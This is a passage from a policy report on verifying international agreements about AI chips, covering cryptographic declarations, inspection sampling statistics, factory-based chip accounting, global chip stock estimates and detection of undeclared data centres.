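5. The body hashes the record and gets 63f5. It combines this with d2b8 to get c817, and combines that with 5d90 to get 1be2, which matches the top seal.

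The body now knows that the Perth record was part of the original declaration, and it has learned nothing about the contents of the other three records. If the state had changed 10,000 chips to 9,000 after handing over the top seal, the result of the last step would not have matched that seal.

Without the random number, someone who suspected there were chips at the Perth address could guess the record by hashing "Perth, 1 chip", "Perth, 2 chips" and so on until a result matched the seal, which would take a computer less than a second. Philippe and colleagues also include a second random number, supplied by the other side, which proves that the state made the seal after receiving that number.

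The same structure works for individual chips. A set of 100,000 chip records would have 17 levels of joining, so opening one record would mean handing over 17 other seals. At 32 bytes each, those seals would total only 544 bytes.

#### Refinements for a chip registry

Opening a record in the four-site version reveals roughly how many sites there are. To avoid this, Philippe and colleagues lay a grid over the map of North Korea and make a record for each of the grid's 151,200 points, although they expect only 100 to 200 real sites. Most records state that there is no site at that point.

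The grid also lets the international body ask about a particular place. If the body suspects that a warehouse holds chips, the state must open the record for that location. The record shows either that the state had declared the site or that it had committed to saying the site was empty, in which case inspectors would want to visit. A structure arranged by serial number could allow the same check on a chip that a manufacturer had shipped to the country.

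A state could seal its records in layers, one inside another, and reveal the address first, the number of chips shortly before a visit, and the owners' names only if inspectors found a problem. It could also make a new set of seals every quarter that includes the previous quarter's top seal, so that it couldn't rewrite its March declaration in June.

Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, add zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. A country would use these to show that its warheads stay within treaty limits. A country could similarly prove that its sealed site records add up to the 100,000 chips it has declared openly.

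A state could start before any international body exists. The *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes how a country could seal a declaration about its missile silos, use a public random number generator to pick some of them, and show by satellite that those silos were empty. A government could likewise publish the top seal of its chip registry today and open records later if an agreement followed.

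#### What a seal proves

A seal proves that the state has not changed the record since sealing it, but not that the record was ever true. If the Perth site held 12,000 chips when the state sealed a record of 10,000, the record would still match its seal. If the state had left out a fifth site in Hull, the seals for the other four would look exactly the same. Someone still has to visit Perth to count the chips and search for sites the state has not declared.

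Even so, seals force the state to decide whether to include the Hull site before it knows what the inspectors know, and if it leaves the site out, it risks getting caught. Without seals, it could wait to see whether anyone found the site and, if they did, produce a record of it and blame a clerical delay.

The secrecy is also temporary. Records stay revealed once opened, so after enough inspections the body would have most of the list. Philippe and colleagues designed the method for disarmament, where the state would give up its weapons as it revealed them. But chip owners would keep their chips, so the state would still have something to protect after all the records were open.

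Hash functions can also be broken. Researchers have produced two different documents with the same hash under SHA-1, an older function, although experts had expected this for years. Philippe and colleagues suggest letting each side choose a function and combining the two, so that the state could cheat only if both were broken. This would also help with trust, since China might not want to rely on an American function alone.

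### Shielding secrets during a visit

Once a record is open, inspectors may want to visit the site, where they could see much more than the record contains. The usual answer is managed access, in which the host shields anything sensitive that is unrelated to the inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets out detailed rules for this in challenge inspections, but no state requested one in the convention's first 25 years.

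The host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical tests to showing whether banned substances are present. It may also ask inspectors to enter only a certain number of buildings of their choice. It must still allow as much access as it can. If it keeps something covered, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that nothing is wrong, perhaps by lifting part of the cover or letting an inspector look in from the doorway.

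Inspectors visit a data centre to see its computers, so the host can't simply cover them as it could at a chemical plant. But inspectors counting chips only need to read serial numbers and test that the chips are real, without seeing what the chips are computing. The operator could log off the machines and cover screens, tenants' names and most of the cabling. Baker describes a similar compromise under New START, in which soft covers over the front ends of missiles let inspectors count the warheads without seeing their design.

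If a military laboratory refused to let inspectors into a room, staff could bring selected chips out to the gate. The inspectors could confirm that those chips existed, but not how many others were in the room.

The convention's timetable would be too slow for chips. The host can wait up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive in the country before letting them into the site. In the meantime, inspectors can check vehicles leaving the site, but not people or their private cars. Unlike a chemical reactor, several dozen AI chips would fit in a car. Scher and colleagues would require access within 24 hours and let officials inspect any person or vehicle leaving the site.

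Hosts also need to know what inspectors take away. Nuclear inspections have included escorts, checks on inspectors' equipment, and cameras that do not transmit live pictures. War on the Rocks suggests letting the inspected side confirm what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. For a chip count, the inspectors' device could store only serial numbers and give the host an identical copy. According to the article, nobody yet knows whether such filtering would work against a determined state.

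### Permission to share company data

Even a willing government may not be allowed to pass on what companies have told it, because secrecy laws often stop officials from disclosing trade secrets. A reporting law should therefore permit sharing with the international body from the start. If a government added that permission later, companies that had reported in confidence would learn that their data was going abroad.

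The United States already has a law like this for chemicals, the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998. American companies report to their own government, which reports to the convention's international body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The act bars the release of confidential business information under the freedom of information law (GovInfo). An exception provides that such information "shall be disclosed" to OPCW staff or other member states when the convention requires it (FindLaw), so officials can't withhold it just because a company objects.

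According to CounselStack, the law also limits the government's reports to the OPCW, which should contain only "the minimum amount of information and data necessary". A separate executive order lets the American office responsible for the convention decide whether other disclosures are in the national interest, but forbids any that would harm national security or law enforcement.

A chip law could copy most of this and list the fields that may be shared. For each chip, the authority might send the type openly, send the serial number, site and owner under seal, and withhold the purchase history.

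The drafters should be more careful about sharing records with other member states. A national law can't control what foreign governments do with the records, so the treaty would have to forbid member states from using them for anything except checking compliance.

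## Checking that declared chips are where the records say

An international body with a state's list of chips can test it by sending inspectors to a listed site to check a random sample. At the invented site in Leeds, which declares 40,000 chips, checking 299 at random gives a 95% chance of noticing if 1% are missing. A host can greatly reduce that chance if it can influence which chips the inspectors check, fetch missing ones in time, or fake them, so much of an inspection consists of preventing these tricks.

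### A visit to a data centre

An annex to Baker's study gives the most detailed procedure for inspecting a data centre, adapting methods that states have accepted for nuclear sites. Baker offers the procedure as evidence that such a system could work, not as a policy recommendation.

The IAEA had to give 24 hours' notice of an inspection under its older agreements, but it can give as little as two hours' notice to states that have accepted its newer rules. A lorry averaging 80 kilometres an hour could bring chips back from 1,900 kilometres away in 24 hours, but from only 160 kilometres away in two. Inspectors could give such short notice only if they were already in the country.

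The inspection notice should name the site but not the serial numbers to be checked. If 400 chips are missing from Leeds and the operator doesn't know which ones the inspectors will ask for, it has to bring back and reinstall all 400. If it knew the 299 serial numbers in advance, only about three of the missing chips would be among them, and one person could carry those back.

Avellar and Grunewald propose that the company send its inventory, shipping and receiving logs, and a map of the racks before the visit. The map lets inspectors find one chip among 5,000 servers and commits the company to a stated location for each chip. On arrival, some inspectors go straight to the exits. Baker proposes that they examine anything leaving the building, or leaving a room that their colleagues haven't reached.

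The next step is to draw serial numbers at random. Neither side should control the draw, so each could submit a sealed number, and a public lottery program could use the two together as its starting point. The inspectors announce the drawn serial numbers a few at a time and allow perhaps 15 minutes for each. A technician shuts down the server that holds the chip and slides it out.

The next steps come from *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which proposes monitoring AI training through chip inspections. Manufacturers often burn a serial number into the chip. Inspectors can read it both by eye and by computer, and both readings should match the list. The inspectors then look for tampering. Someone with unlimited access to a chip can probably defeat its built-in security, but Shavit expects most such attacks to leave physical damage that is very hard to hide.

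Shavit would also let a host send the selected chips to a neutral inspection site, after removing sensitive parts such as storage drives. This might suit a host that doesn't want foreigners in its building, but it would give the host time to bring in a missing chip from a secret site nearby. An inspector should therefore at least see each chip in its rack before it leaves.

#### Chips that are not on the site's list

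Suppose Leeds has 2,000 extra chips running alongside the declared 40,000. To find them, the inspectors would also need to pick random positions on the floor and look up the chips there on the list. About one chip in 21 would be an extra, so checking 62 chips would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. Counting the servers should work too, because 42,000 chips fill 5,250 servers instead of 5,000.

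Extra chips could also be in a storeroom, an office or a hidden room. Baker suggests searching the rooms that supposedly contain no chips, and comparing the building with its plans. IAEA inspectors already compare the design a state has submitted for a nuclear site with what they see there, according to the non-profit NTI. Satellite images could show new construction between visits.

Inspectors could also interview technicians. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists interviews among the methods that need little new technology, but the results depend on how well the people involved can lie.

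#### When a chip is missing

The operator may have a good explanation for a missing chip, such as a repair ticket. The inspectors should confirm it with the repair firm and treat the chip as missing until then. If three of the 299 sampled chips are missing, the best estimate for the whole site is 400 missing chips, but the true number could plausibly be from about 80 to nearly 1,200. The body would then need a larger sample or a full count, and it could ask the national authority to trace the missing serial numbers.

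If 1% of a site's entries are out of date because nobody recorded the repairs, 95% of samples will contain at least one discrepancy, even if the operator is honest. Inspectors who see this at every site might stop taking discrepancies seriously. The body could let operators correct their lists just before the sample is drawn, as long as chips marked "in repair" or "in transit" can still be selected.

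### How many chips to check

Suppose a share *f* of the chips on the list is missing. The chance that one random check finds its chip present is 1 − *f*. The chance that *n* independent checks all find their chips present is (1 − *f*)^*n*. The detection probability, meaning the chance that at least one check finds a missing chip, is therefore:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

At Leeds *f* is 0.01. Since 0.99^299 is just under 0.05, 299 checks give a detection probability of just over 95%.

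By the same formula, a detection probability of at least *p* requires *n* ≥ ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *f*) checks. For 95% detection and a small *f*, the minimum is close to 3 divided by *f*.

| Declared chips | Missing chips | Share missing | Checks for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 5% | 59 |
| 40,000 | 400 | 1% | 299 |
| 5 million | 5,000 | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 20 million | 5,000 | 0.025% | 11,982 |

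Baker uses the same formula, which slightly overstates how many chips inspectors need to check because it allows them to draw the same chip twice. At a site with 1,000 chips, 10 of them missing, checking about 260 different chips would be enough, instead of 299.

If 400 or more chips were missing at Leeds, inspectors who checked 299 would be unlikely to find all 299 in place. Finding them all doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that every chip at the site is there. If 40 were missing, the same check would find nothing wrong about three times out of four.

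#### Why a growing stock costs more to check

A hidden stock of 5,000 chips can do the same amount of computing whether the declared stock is 5 million or 20 million chips. But its share of the larger stock is a quarter as big, so inspectors need four times as many checks to find it. The largest case in the table is close to Epoch AI's count of the world total.

Shavit's estimates grow in the same way. For a 90% chance of catching a training run of about 10^25 operations within 30 days, inspectors would need to check 771 chips a year if the owner had 100,000, and about 77,000 if it had 10 million. Shavit is looking for chips used in a forbidden run, so *f* becomes the share of chips used in it, multiplied by the chance that each of those chips saved a record of the run. If chips save a record every ten days on average, that chance is 95% over 30 days.

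The 12,000 checks would provide assurance about individual countries as well as the world total. They amount to about six chips in every 10,000, and inspectors who applied that rate everywhere would have roughly a 95% chance of noticing 5,000 missing chips, whether one country diverted them all or ten conspired to divert 500 each, a possibility that worries Shavit. But the same rate means only 24 checks at Leeds, with a 21% chance of noticing that 400 chips had gone. Assurance about each site therefore requires far more checks than assurance about each country.

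Faster chips also increase the number of checks needed. Fewer than 2,500 B200s match the computing power of 5,000 H100s, so finding the same amount of missing computing power in a stock of B200s takes more than twice as many checks. For a mixed stock, the draw could make each chip's chance of selection proportional to its TPP. Financial auditors similarly make large invoices more likely to be selected than small ones.

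### What happens when the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that the choice is random, that nobody moves chips during the visit and that nobody can copy a chip's identity.

Suppose the operator says that a hall with 4,000 of the 40,000 chips is closed for maintenance, and the operator's map places all 400 missing chips there. The inspectors could then check every chip in the rest of the building and find nothing wrong. They should keep the closed hall's chips in the draw and report any they can't reach as unconfirmed.

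Moving chips during an inspection weakens the check more gradually. If the operator can fetch 80% of the missing chips that come up in the draw before the inspectors reach the rack, the share of the list that is effectively missing falls from 1% to 0.2%. The 299 checks then have a 45% chance of finding a missing chip instead of 95%, and getting back to 95% would take 1,497 checks. Announcing the numbers in small batches and watching the doors is much less work.

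If the host replaces the missing chips with decoys that carry copied serial numbers, and inspectors recognise only half of them, the chance of detection falls to 78%, and inspectors need 598 checks to restore it. If they recognise none, no sample is large enough. Checking the chip's secret key makes copying much harder, but a state might extract the key. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of ways to verify chip rules, rates ordinary inspections as ready to use. But it cites Brundage and colleagues, who judged the most demanding kind of audit, which would include destroying some chips to examine them, "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

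Inspectors who try to save time by checking every chip in a few servers are less likely to notice a theft, because a thief would probably take whole servers. Each server holds eight chips, so inspectors can check 304 chips by opening 38 servers. But if 1% of the servers are missing, a sample of 38 gives only a 32% chance of noticing. The inspectors need to look for 299 different servers, though checking one chip in each may be enough.

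### Between visits

A site could lose 5,000 chips the day after it passes an inspection. At the speed assumed earlier for comparing thresholds, 5,000 H100s could perform about 1.3 × 10^25 operations in a month, roughly four times what DeepSeek used to train V3, and 1.6 × 10^26 in a year.

The IAEA (2025) aims to detect a diversion of highly enriched uranium within one month. After military attacks interrupted its inspections in Iran, it warned that the longer it could not verify the declared material, the greater the risk that it could give no assurance about that material. An old inspection is similarly weak evidence of where chips are today.

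Inspectors can visit more often without doing more checks in total. If the 400 chips stay missing, checking 100 chips a month gives inspectors a 63% chance of noticing in the first month and a 95% chance by the end of the third. That is about as many checks as one large inspection of 299 chips. Doing all 299 checks every month would make early detection more likely but would take three times as many checks.

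#### Cameras and exits

Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors point their own cameras at the chips to see whether anyone removes, adds or alters any. They also propose routing everything that enters or leaves through a few access points that the host and the inspectors watch together. Data centres already have fences and cameras, which Scher and Thiergart think would probably be sufficient if both sides could use them. START I offers a precedent because it allowed continuous monitoring of certain missile facilities, according to Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*.

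These measures greatly reduce the number of chips to check only if they work well. If the cameras have a 50% chance of catching the removal of 400 chips, inspectors still need 230 checks to bring the combined chance to 95%, which is 69 fewer than without cameras. If the monitored exits have a 90% chance of catching the removal, 69 checks are enough. These figures assume that the two methods fail independently, but a government that can force guards to ignore a removal may also be able to interfere with the inspection.

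Permanent inspectors would be more expensive. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would require continuous verification at declared sites, probably through some combination of cameras, inspectors and mechanisms on the chips. Keeping one inspector on duty around the clock takes about five people, so covering 335 sites, the low estimate for the number of data centres above 10 megawatts, would take nearly 1,700. The IAEA has about 350 inspectors worldwide, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety*.

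#### Seals and holding periods

A seal is a numbered tag or closure that shows damage if someone opens it. Inspectors could check 2,000 boxed chips once, seal the storeroom, and examine only the seal on the next visit. Seals would be a nuisance on working racks, because technicians have to open the racks whenever a chip fails. The IAEA verified more than 24,000 seals in 2025 and maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Four cameras at each of 335 data centres, enough to cover little more than the exits, would nearly match the IAEA's total.

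A warehouse operator who receives and ships chips every day can claim to an inspector that any missing chip left yesterday. Baker would require sites to hold chips for a minimum period before shipping them. If a warehouse handles 1,000 chips a day and must keep each for ten days, about 10,000 should always be there to inspect. The operator would need to report each arrival before knowing whether an inspector was coming. Otherwise, it could leave a chip out of the records and ship it the same day. The IAEA has a similar arrangement, called mailbox declarations, at some nuclear plants.

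### What the inspections would cost

Baker compared the likely number of data centre visits with the IAEA's 2,900 field inspections a year in 2019 and 2020. Estimates at the time put the number of large data centres between 100 and 1,000, and fewer than that contained advanced AI chips. Baker concluded that the number of inspections could stay roughly similar to the IAEA's even if the industry grew considerably.

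The industry has since grown, but the IAEA's workload has hardly changed. The agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 2025, according to Xinhua. The table below compares that workload with Koopmanschap and Barten's figures for the number of data centres.

The IAEA's safeguards work gives a rough idea of the cost of inspections. In 2022, its safeguards department had a regular budget of €152 million, plus €26 million in extra contributions, and carried out 2,975 verifications. That is about €60,000 per verification, including laboratories, equipment and office staff. In 2023, its inspectors spent 14,302 days in the field on 3,136 verifications, or about four and a half days on each.

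| Data centres visited | How often | Visits a year | Compared with the IAEA's 3,000 | Cost at €60,000 a visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10 MW | Yearly | 335 to 1,325 | 0.1 to 0.4 times | €20 million to €80 million |
| Above 10 MW | Quarterly | 1,340 to 5,300 | 0.4 to 1.8 times | €80 million to €320 million |
| Above 10 MW | Monthly | 4,020 to 15,900 | 1.3 to 5.3 times | €240 million to €950 million |
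| Above 0.1 MW | Yearly | 10,000 to 30,000 | 3 to 10 times | €600 million to €1.8 billion |

Baker's conclusion still holds for quarterly visits to large sites, but not for visits to every site with about 100 H100s. The totals are probably too high, because many of these buildings contain few or no AI chips. The chips' owners could still afford any of these programmes, since 100,000 H100s cost about $3 billion at 2025 prices.

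Inspectors could cover small sites by drawing chip serial numbers at random from a worldwide list. At six checks per 10,000 chips each month, a site with 100 chips would on average be visited about once every 17 months, while Leeds would have an average of 24 chips drawn each month.

The number of inspectors needed also looks manageable. Shavit considered a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and estimated that catching a run of 10^25 operations would take 232,000 checks a year. At 1,000 checks per inspector, that meant 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had. For today's 20 million chips, checking every month for 5,000 missing chips takes about 144,000 checks a year, or 144 inspectors at the same rate. But the rate of 1,000 checks a year is Shavit's assumption, and it leaves out time spent searching storerooms and watching doors.

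Baker assumed that examining one chip would put 100 chips out of use for a day, presumably because chips work in groups. On that assumption, data centres would lose about 0.2% of the world's AI computing time to 144,000 checks.

States may object to the number of visits more than to their cost. Wasil and colleagues note that New START allowed 18 inspections a year. If a state with 60 large data centres accepted the same limit, and inspectors chose 18 different sites at random, a site that had lost chips would have a 30% chance of a visit that year. Checking more chips at the other sites wouldn't raise that chance. Scher and Thiergart suggest moving chips into fewer buildings, and the current owners could still use their chips remotely. If all the chips were in 18 buildings, inspectors could visit every building each year.

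## Looking for chips missing from the records

Sampling cannot find chips that a state left off its list, so an international body needs other evidence to check whether a declaration is complete. It can add up every chip the factories make and subtract those it can account for, which can reveal that chips are missing but not where they are. It can also search the country for buildings with undeclared chips, though finding one hidden site does not show how many others there are.

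### Counting from the factory

For any one country, the calculation is:

expected stock = opening stock + chips made at home + imports − exports − chips destroyed

Suppose a state starts the year with 60,000 chips, makes none, imports 75,000, exports 3,000 and destroys 2,000. It should have 130,000 at the end of the year, so if it declares only 100,000, it has to explain where the other 30,000 went.

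A national authority does the same subtraction with its own sellers' and owners' reports. The international body would use manufacturers' and other governments' figures instead, so the state could not adjust both sets of figures to match. Smuggling can still make the shortage appear in the wrong country. If a smuggler moves 5,000 chips from Malaysia to China without export papers, Malaysia will appear to be missing 5,000 chips, and China's figures will balance.

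Koopmanschap and Barten would follow each new chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to a monitored building. Inspectors could use the manufacturing steps to work out what they would need to record.

| Stage | What happens | What inspectors would record |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | A factory prints many copies of a processor, called dies, on a silicon wafer | Wafers started and finished; working and failed dies |
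| Memory | A memory maker builds stacks of high-bandwidth memory | Stacks made, and who bought them |
| Packaging | A plant joins dies and memory stacks into finished chips | Dies and stacks received; chips completed; rejects |
| Testing | The maker checks each chip and gives it an identity | Serial numbers and cryptographic identities; failures |
| First sale | The maker ships the chip | Serial number, buyer and delivery address |

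Inspectors can check these records against each other. An 80 GB H100 contains one die and five memory stacks, so 100,000 of them use 500,000 stacks. If the memory makers delivered 520,000, the packaging plant has to show inspectors the other 20,000, which would be enough for 4,000 more chips.

Inspectors need to check failed dies closely. A standard wafer has room for about 60 dies of the H100's size, so 20,000 wafers hold about 1.2 million. If 80% of them work, the factory has 960,000 good dies, and if 75% work, it has 900,000. Inspectors who accepted the factory's failure rate without testing it could be wrong by 60,000 dies. But a spare die is of little use without packaging and high-bandwidth memory, and according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, these limited AI chip production in 2025, not the supply of dies. Counts at those two stages would therefore probably give the tightest limit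 on the number of chips.

AI chips depend on a manageable number of fabrication plants, fewer than 20 according to Scher and Thiergart, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that no other company can match TSMC's advanced packaging in scale or quality. They judge that tracking from the factory would be technically sufficient today. If tracking failed, states could halt production. However, their analysis leaves out legal, commercial and political objections, which could be serious. For example, chip makers are especially reluctant to let competitors see their failure rates and customer lists.

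Factory monitoring covers only new chips. For older ones, the body would depend on sales records. Most of these should still exist because the chips were sold so recently. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's AI computing power tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of the computing power sold by the end of that year was less than a year old.

### How many chips exist and who owns them

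Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's world total of 20.2 million "chips", which is based on company accounts, analysts' figures and press reports. The unit appears to be H100-equivalents, not physical chips, because Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at around 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly a quarter of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million. The number of physical chips happened to be similar. The quarterly figures in Epoch AI's *AI chip production*, which stop partway through the last quarter of 2025, add up to about 20.7 million.

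| Category, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Sold worldwide | 20.2 million | 100% |
| Traced to a named company | 15.7 million | 78% |
| Chinese owners, as one group | 1.12 million | 6% |
| Other owners, some of them unknown | 3.36 million | 17% |
| In buildings that Epoch AI had located, whoever owned them | About 3 million | 15% |

Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power, so an international body could account for most of it by checking those five companies' inventories.

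The 3.36 million H100-equivalents held by other owners are more of a problem, because they belong to a mixture of smaller known companies and unidentified owners. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves smuggled chips out of its Chinese total, so any that appear in the sales figures must be counted under another owner. If all 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI thinks smugglers took to China were in this group, they would make up about a fifth of it.

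Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work could trace much of the untraced 4.5 million, leaving something like a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. But the limit holds only if the known owners are hiding nothing. It also leaves out chips from smaller makers such as China's Cambricon, because Epoch AI's figures cover only five chip designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei).

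Epoch AI looked only for large facilities, so the 15% does not measure how many chips a determined search could locate. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that many data centres under 100 megawatts "could add up to significant levels of AI compute", and that some sites are too obscure to appear in any news report or database.

All these totals are now well out of date. The production figures add up to about 12.6 million H100-equivalents in mid-2025, and Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over a year. That suggests a total of about 33 million by mid-2026. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the computing power sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. If that rate continued, the total would be around 50 million by the end of 2026.

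### How accurate the records must be

A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents was about 0.5% of the 20.2 million sold by the end of 2025. To rule out one such cluster, the combined error in the production and scrap records must be smaller than that. As the total grows, the same cluster becomes a smaller share of it: 0.3% of 33 million and 0.2% of 50 million. The records therefore have to become more accurate every year to detect the same number of missing chips.

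The error needs to be well below 0.5%, because a body that raised an alarm over every small discrepancy would soon lose credibility. Suppose the body wants a 95% chance of noticing that 100,000 chips are missing, and will accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when none are. Assume that the errors in the whole calculation follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The body should then raise the alarm when the unexplained amount exceeds 1.645σ. To notice the missing chips 95% of the time, it needs 100,000 to be at least another 1.645σ above that threshold. So 3.29σ can be at most 100,000, and σ at most about 30,400, which is 0.15% of 20.2 million or 0.09% of 33 million.

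Public estimates are much less accurate than this. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of its 90% ranges span roughly a factor of two. Errors for different chips partly cancel out, but even a 10% error in the world total would be 2 million H100-equivalents, or twenty of these clusters.

Checking manufacturers' records should work far better than subtracting one large estimate from another. If every chip has a serial number, the international body can use the records to look for particular chips that nobody has declared. But two sources of error would remain.

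One way to hide chips is to report them as scrap. At the American supercomputing centre's failure rate of 0.45% a year, a stock of 20.2 million chips would lose about 91,000 a year to ordinary breakdowns, almost as many as there are in the cluster the body is looking for. Officials would therefore have to see broken chips destroyed, as the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues requires, rather than rely on owners' reports.

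The other is timing. Epoch AI notes that makers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers, and that chips can take weeks or months more to start running in a data centre. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of these chips in the third quarter of 2026, or roughly 150,000 a week. If Google counted its chips a week before Broadcom closed its books, the difference between their totals would be larger than the cluster. Everyone would have to count on the same day and list the chips in transit by serial number.

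### Chips made in China

For a country that makes no AI chips, the calculation depends on records kept abroad, mostly in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. China also makes its own chips. Huawei expects to ship around 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, roughly double its 2025 volume, according to The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*. In its production figures, Epoch AI counts Huawei's Ascend 910C as a little over three-quarters of an H100. If all 1.5 million chips were 910Cs, they would equal about 1.15 million H100s, and a 10% error in the count would be about 115,000 H100-equivalents.

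Outsiders' estimates are probably off by more than that. Epoch AI's table gives the same round figure, 100,000 of Huawei's older 910B chips, for every quarter of 2024, with a note not to take the ranges "too literally". Epoch AI's 90% range for the 910C in 2025 is about 39,000 H100-equivalents wide each quarter, or about 155,000 for the whole year if the errors all went in the same direction.

Estimates of China's total also vary a great deal.

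- Epoch AI put Chinese companies' holdings at about 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips or computing they rent abroad.
- ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes both and arrives at about 2.8 million. A separate calculation, based on the needs of Chinese AI models, gave nearly the same answer, but ChinaTalk is confident only that the figure is right to within a factor of ten.
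- Epoch AI also used customs and production data to estimate that about 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there.

Much of the disagreement comes from counting different things. An inspector in China would not expect to find chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia, for example. Even allowing for this, the uncertainty is many times larger than a cluster of 100,000 chips.

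Outsiders know about China's chip factories, but not how many chips they produce. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory could not make leading AI chips today because it would be too large and complex to hide. Under their scheme, any plant that inspectors could not track would have to stop production. China would be very unlikely to accept this without similar inspections of TSMC and the American chip makers.

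Without access, the body could try to estimate output from the number of chipmaking machines in the country. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend tracking the machines as well as the chips, but this may become less useful. Huawei has announced ways to make nearly state-of-the-art chips without the most advanced machines. In July 2026 Reuters reported, citing a single source, that a state-owned Chinese company had begun mass-producing an older type of lithography machine. Chinese chip makers want to increase production of advanced wafers, for AI chips and other products, from roughly 30,000 a month in 2025 to more than 500,000 by 2030. If they come close to that, a factory count that leaves out China will cover a shrinking share of the world total.

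Chinese exports would spread the problem to other countries. Once Huawei sells large numbers of chips abroad, the body would no longer have a full record of what those countries import, unless their customs records filled the gap.

### Searching for undeclared sites

A data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, and its cooling equipment is often visible from above. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how this and other signs weaken as a site gets smaller. The table gives their findings for sites that nobody is trying to hide, along with Scher and colleagues' rating of sales records.

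| H100-equivalents | Power | Satellite images | Electricity data | Suppliers' records and informants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | Detectable | A very large load, though some cryptocurrency mines draw up to 500 MW | Most useful: many workers, permits and large orders |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Mostly detectable, from cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Visible to the power company, but similar to a smelter, paper mill or large hospital | Sales records very useful; still many possible witnesses |
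| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Hard to tell from a hospital, hotel or supermarket | Similar to a cold store or large hotel | Sales records very useful; fewer witnesses |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | No distinctive sign; the site fits in a 12-metre container | One of millions of similar American customers | Sales records only somewhat useful; very few witnesses |

The change between 10,000 and 1,000 H100-equivalents comes mainly from cooling. A site with 10,000 needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor, but it usually has cooling equipment typical of a much larger building. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. Such towers are economical only above about 5 to 10 megawatts. At 1 megawatt, operators typically use air-cooled units like those on ordinary offices.

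#### Clymer's classifier

The figure of 10,000 depends heavily on one test. In 2025 the researcher Joshua Clymer published software that tries to recognise data centres in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. One of the 0.5-megawatt sites was a university cluster.

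Four sites are too few to show that the software cannot find small data centres. If it could find half of them, it would still miss all four about 6% of the time. Finding every site above 10 megawatts is also weak evidence of reliability if the sample was small. If there were ten large sites, software that missed a quarter of such sites on average would still find all ten about 6% of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that their figure comes from a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

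False alarms matter too. If a country had a million buildings big enough to check and the software wrongly flagged one in a thousand, inspectors would have to rule out 1,000 buildings, perhaps to find one data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore see satellite images as a first filter, to combine with other evidence.

#### Other ways to look

Electricity records are useful because they are largely independent of satellite images. A building that looks like a warehouse but uses 10 megawatts day and night deserves a closer look. However, the body would need the power company's cooperation, and the state may own the power company. Satellites can photograph a site without anyone's permission. Aircraft can take much sharper pictures, but they need access to the country's airspace and can still photograph only the outside of a building.

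Sensors that pick up vibration or noise can help confirm an underground site, but they have to be nearby, so the body must already know roughly where to look. Internet traffic is a weak sign of a hidden site, because most of the data in a training run moves between chips inside the building.

Suppliers' records and informants can reveal where chips are, whatever the building looks like. The delivery address on an invoice for 1,000 chips is as informative if they went to an office basement as if they went to a data centre. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective for checking many kinds of claims, including those about chip production. But a small site needs fewer staff and suppliers, so fewer people could report it.

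Open research can cover some sites in China. In November 2026 Epoch AI published an estimate that Huawei's AI data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This is encouraging for measuring large sites from outside, although finding a site that its owner keeps secret is harder.

All these limits get worse if a state is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to hide, but they would not rule out a hidden one with full confidence, and they are less confident about ruling out one with 10,000.

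### Whether to track chips or buildings

Scher and Thiergart, who prefer tracking chips, think a state that already had 5,000 chips could probably hide them at a single site. The site would need about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and twenty such sites could hold 100,000 chips. The same computing power also needs less electricity every year, because chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt as the year before.

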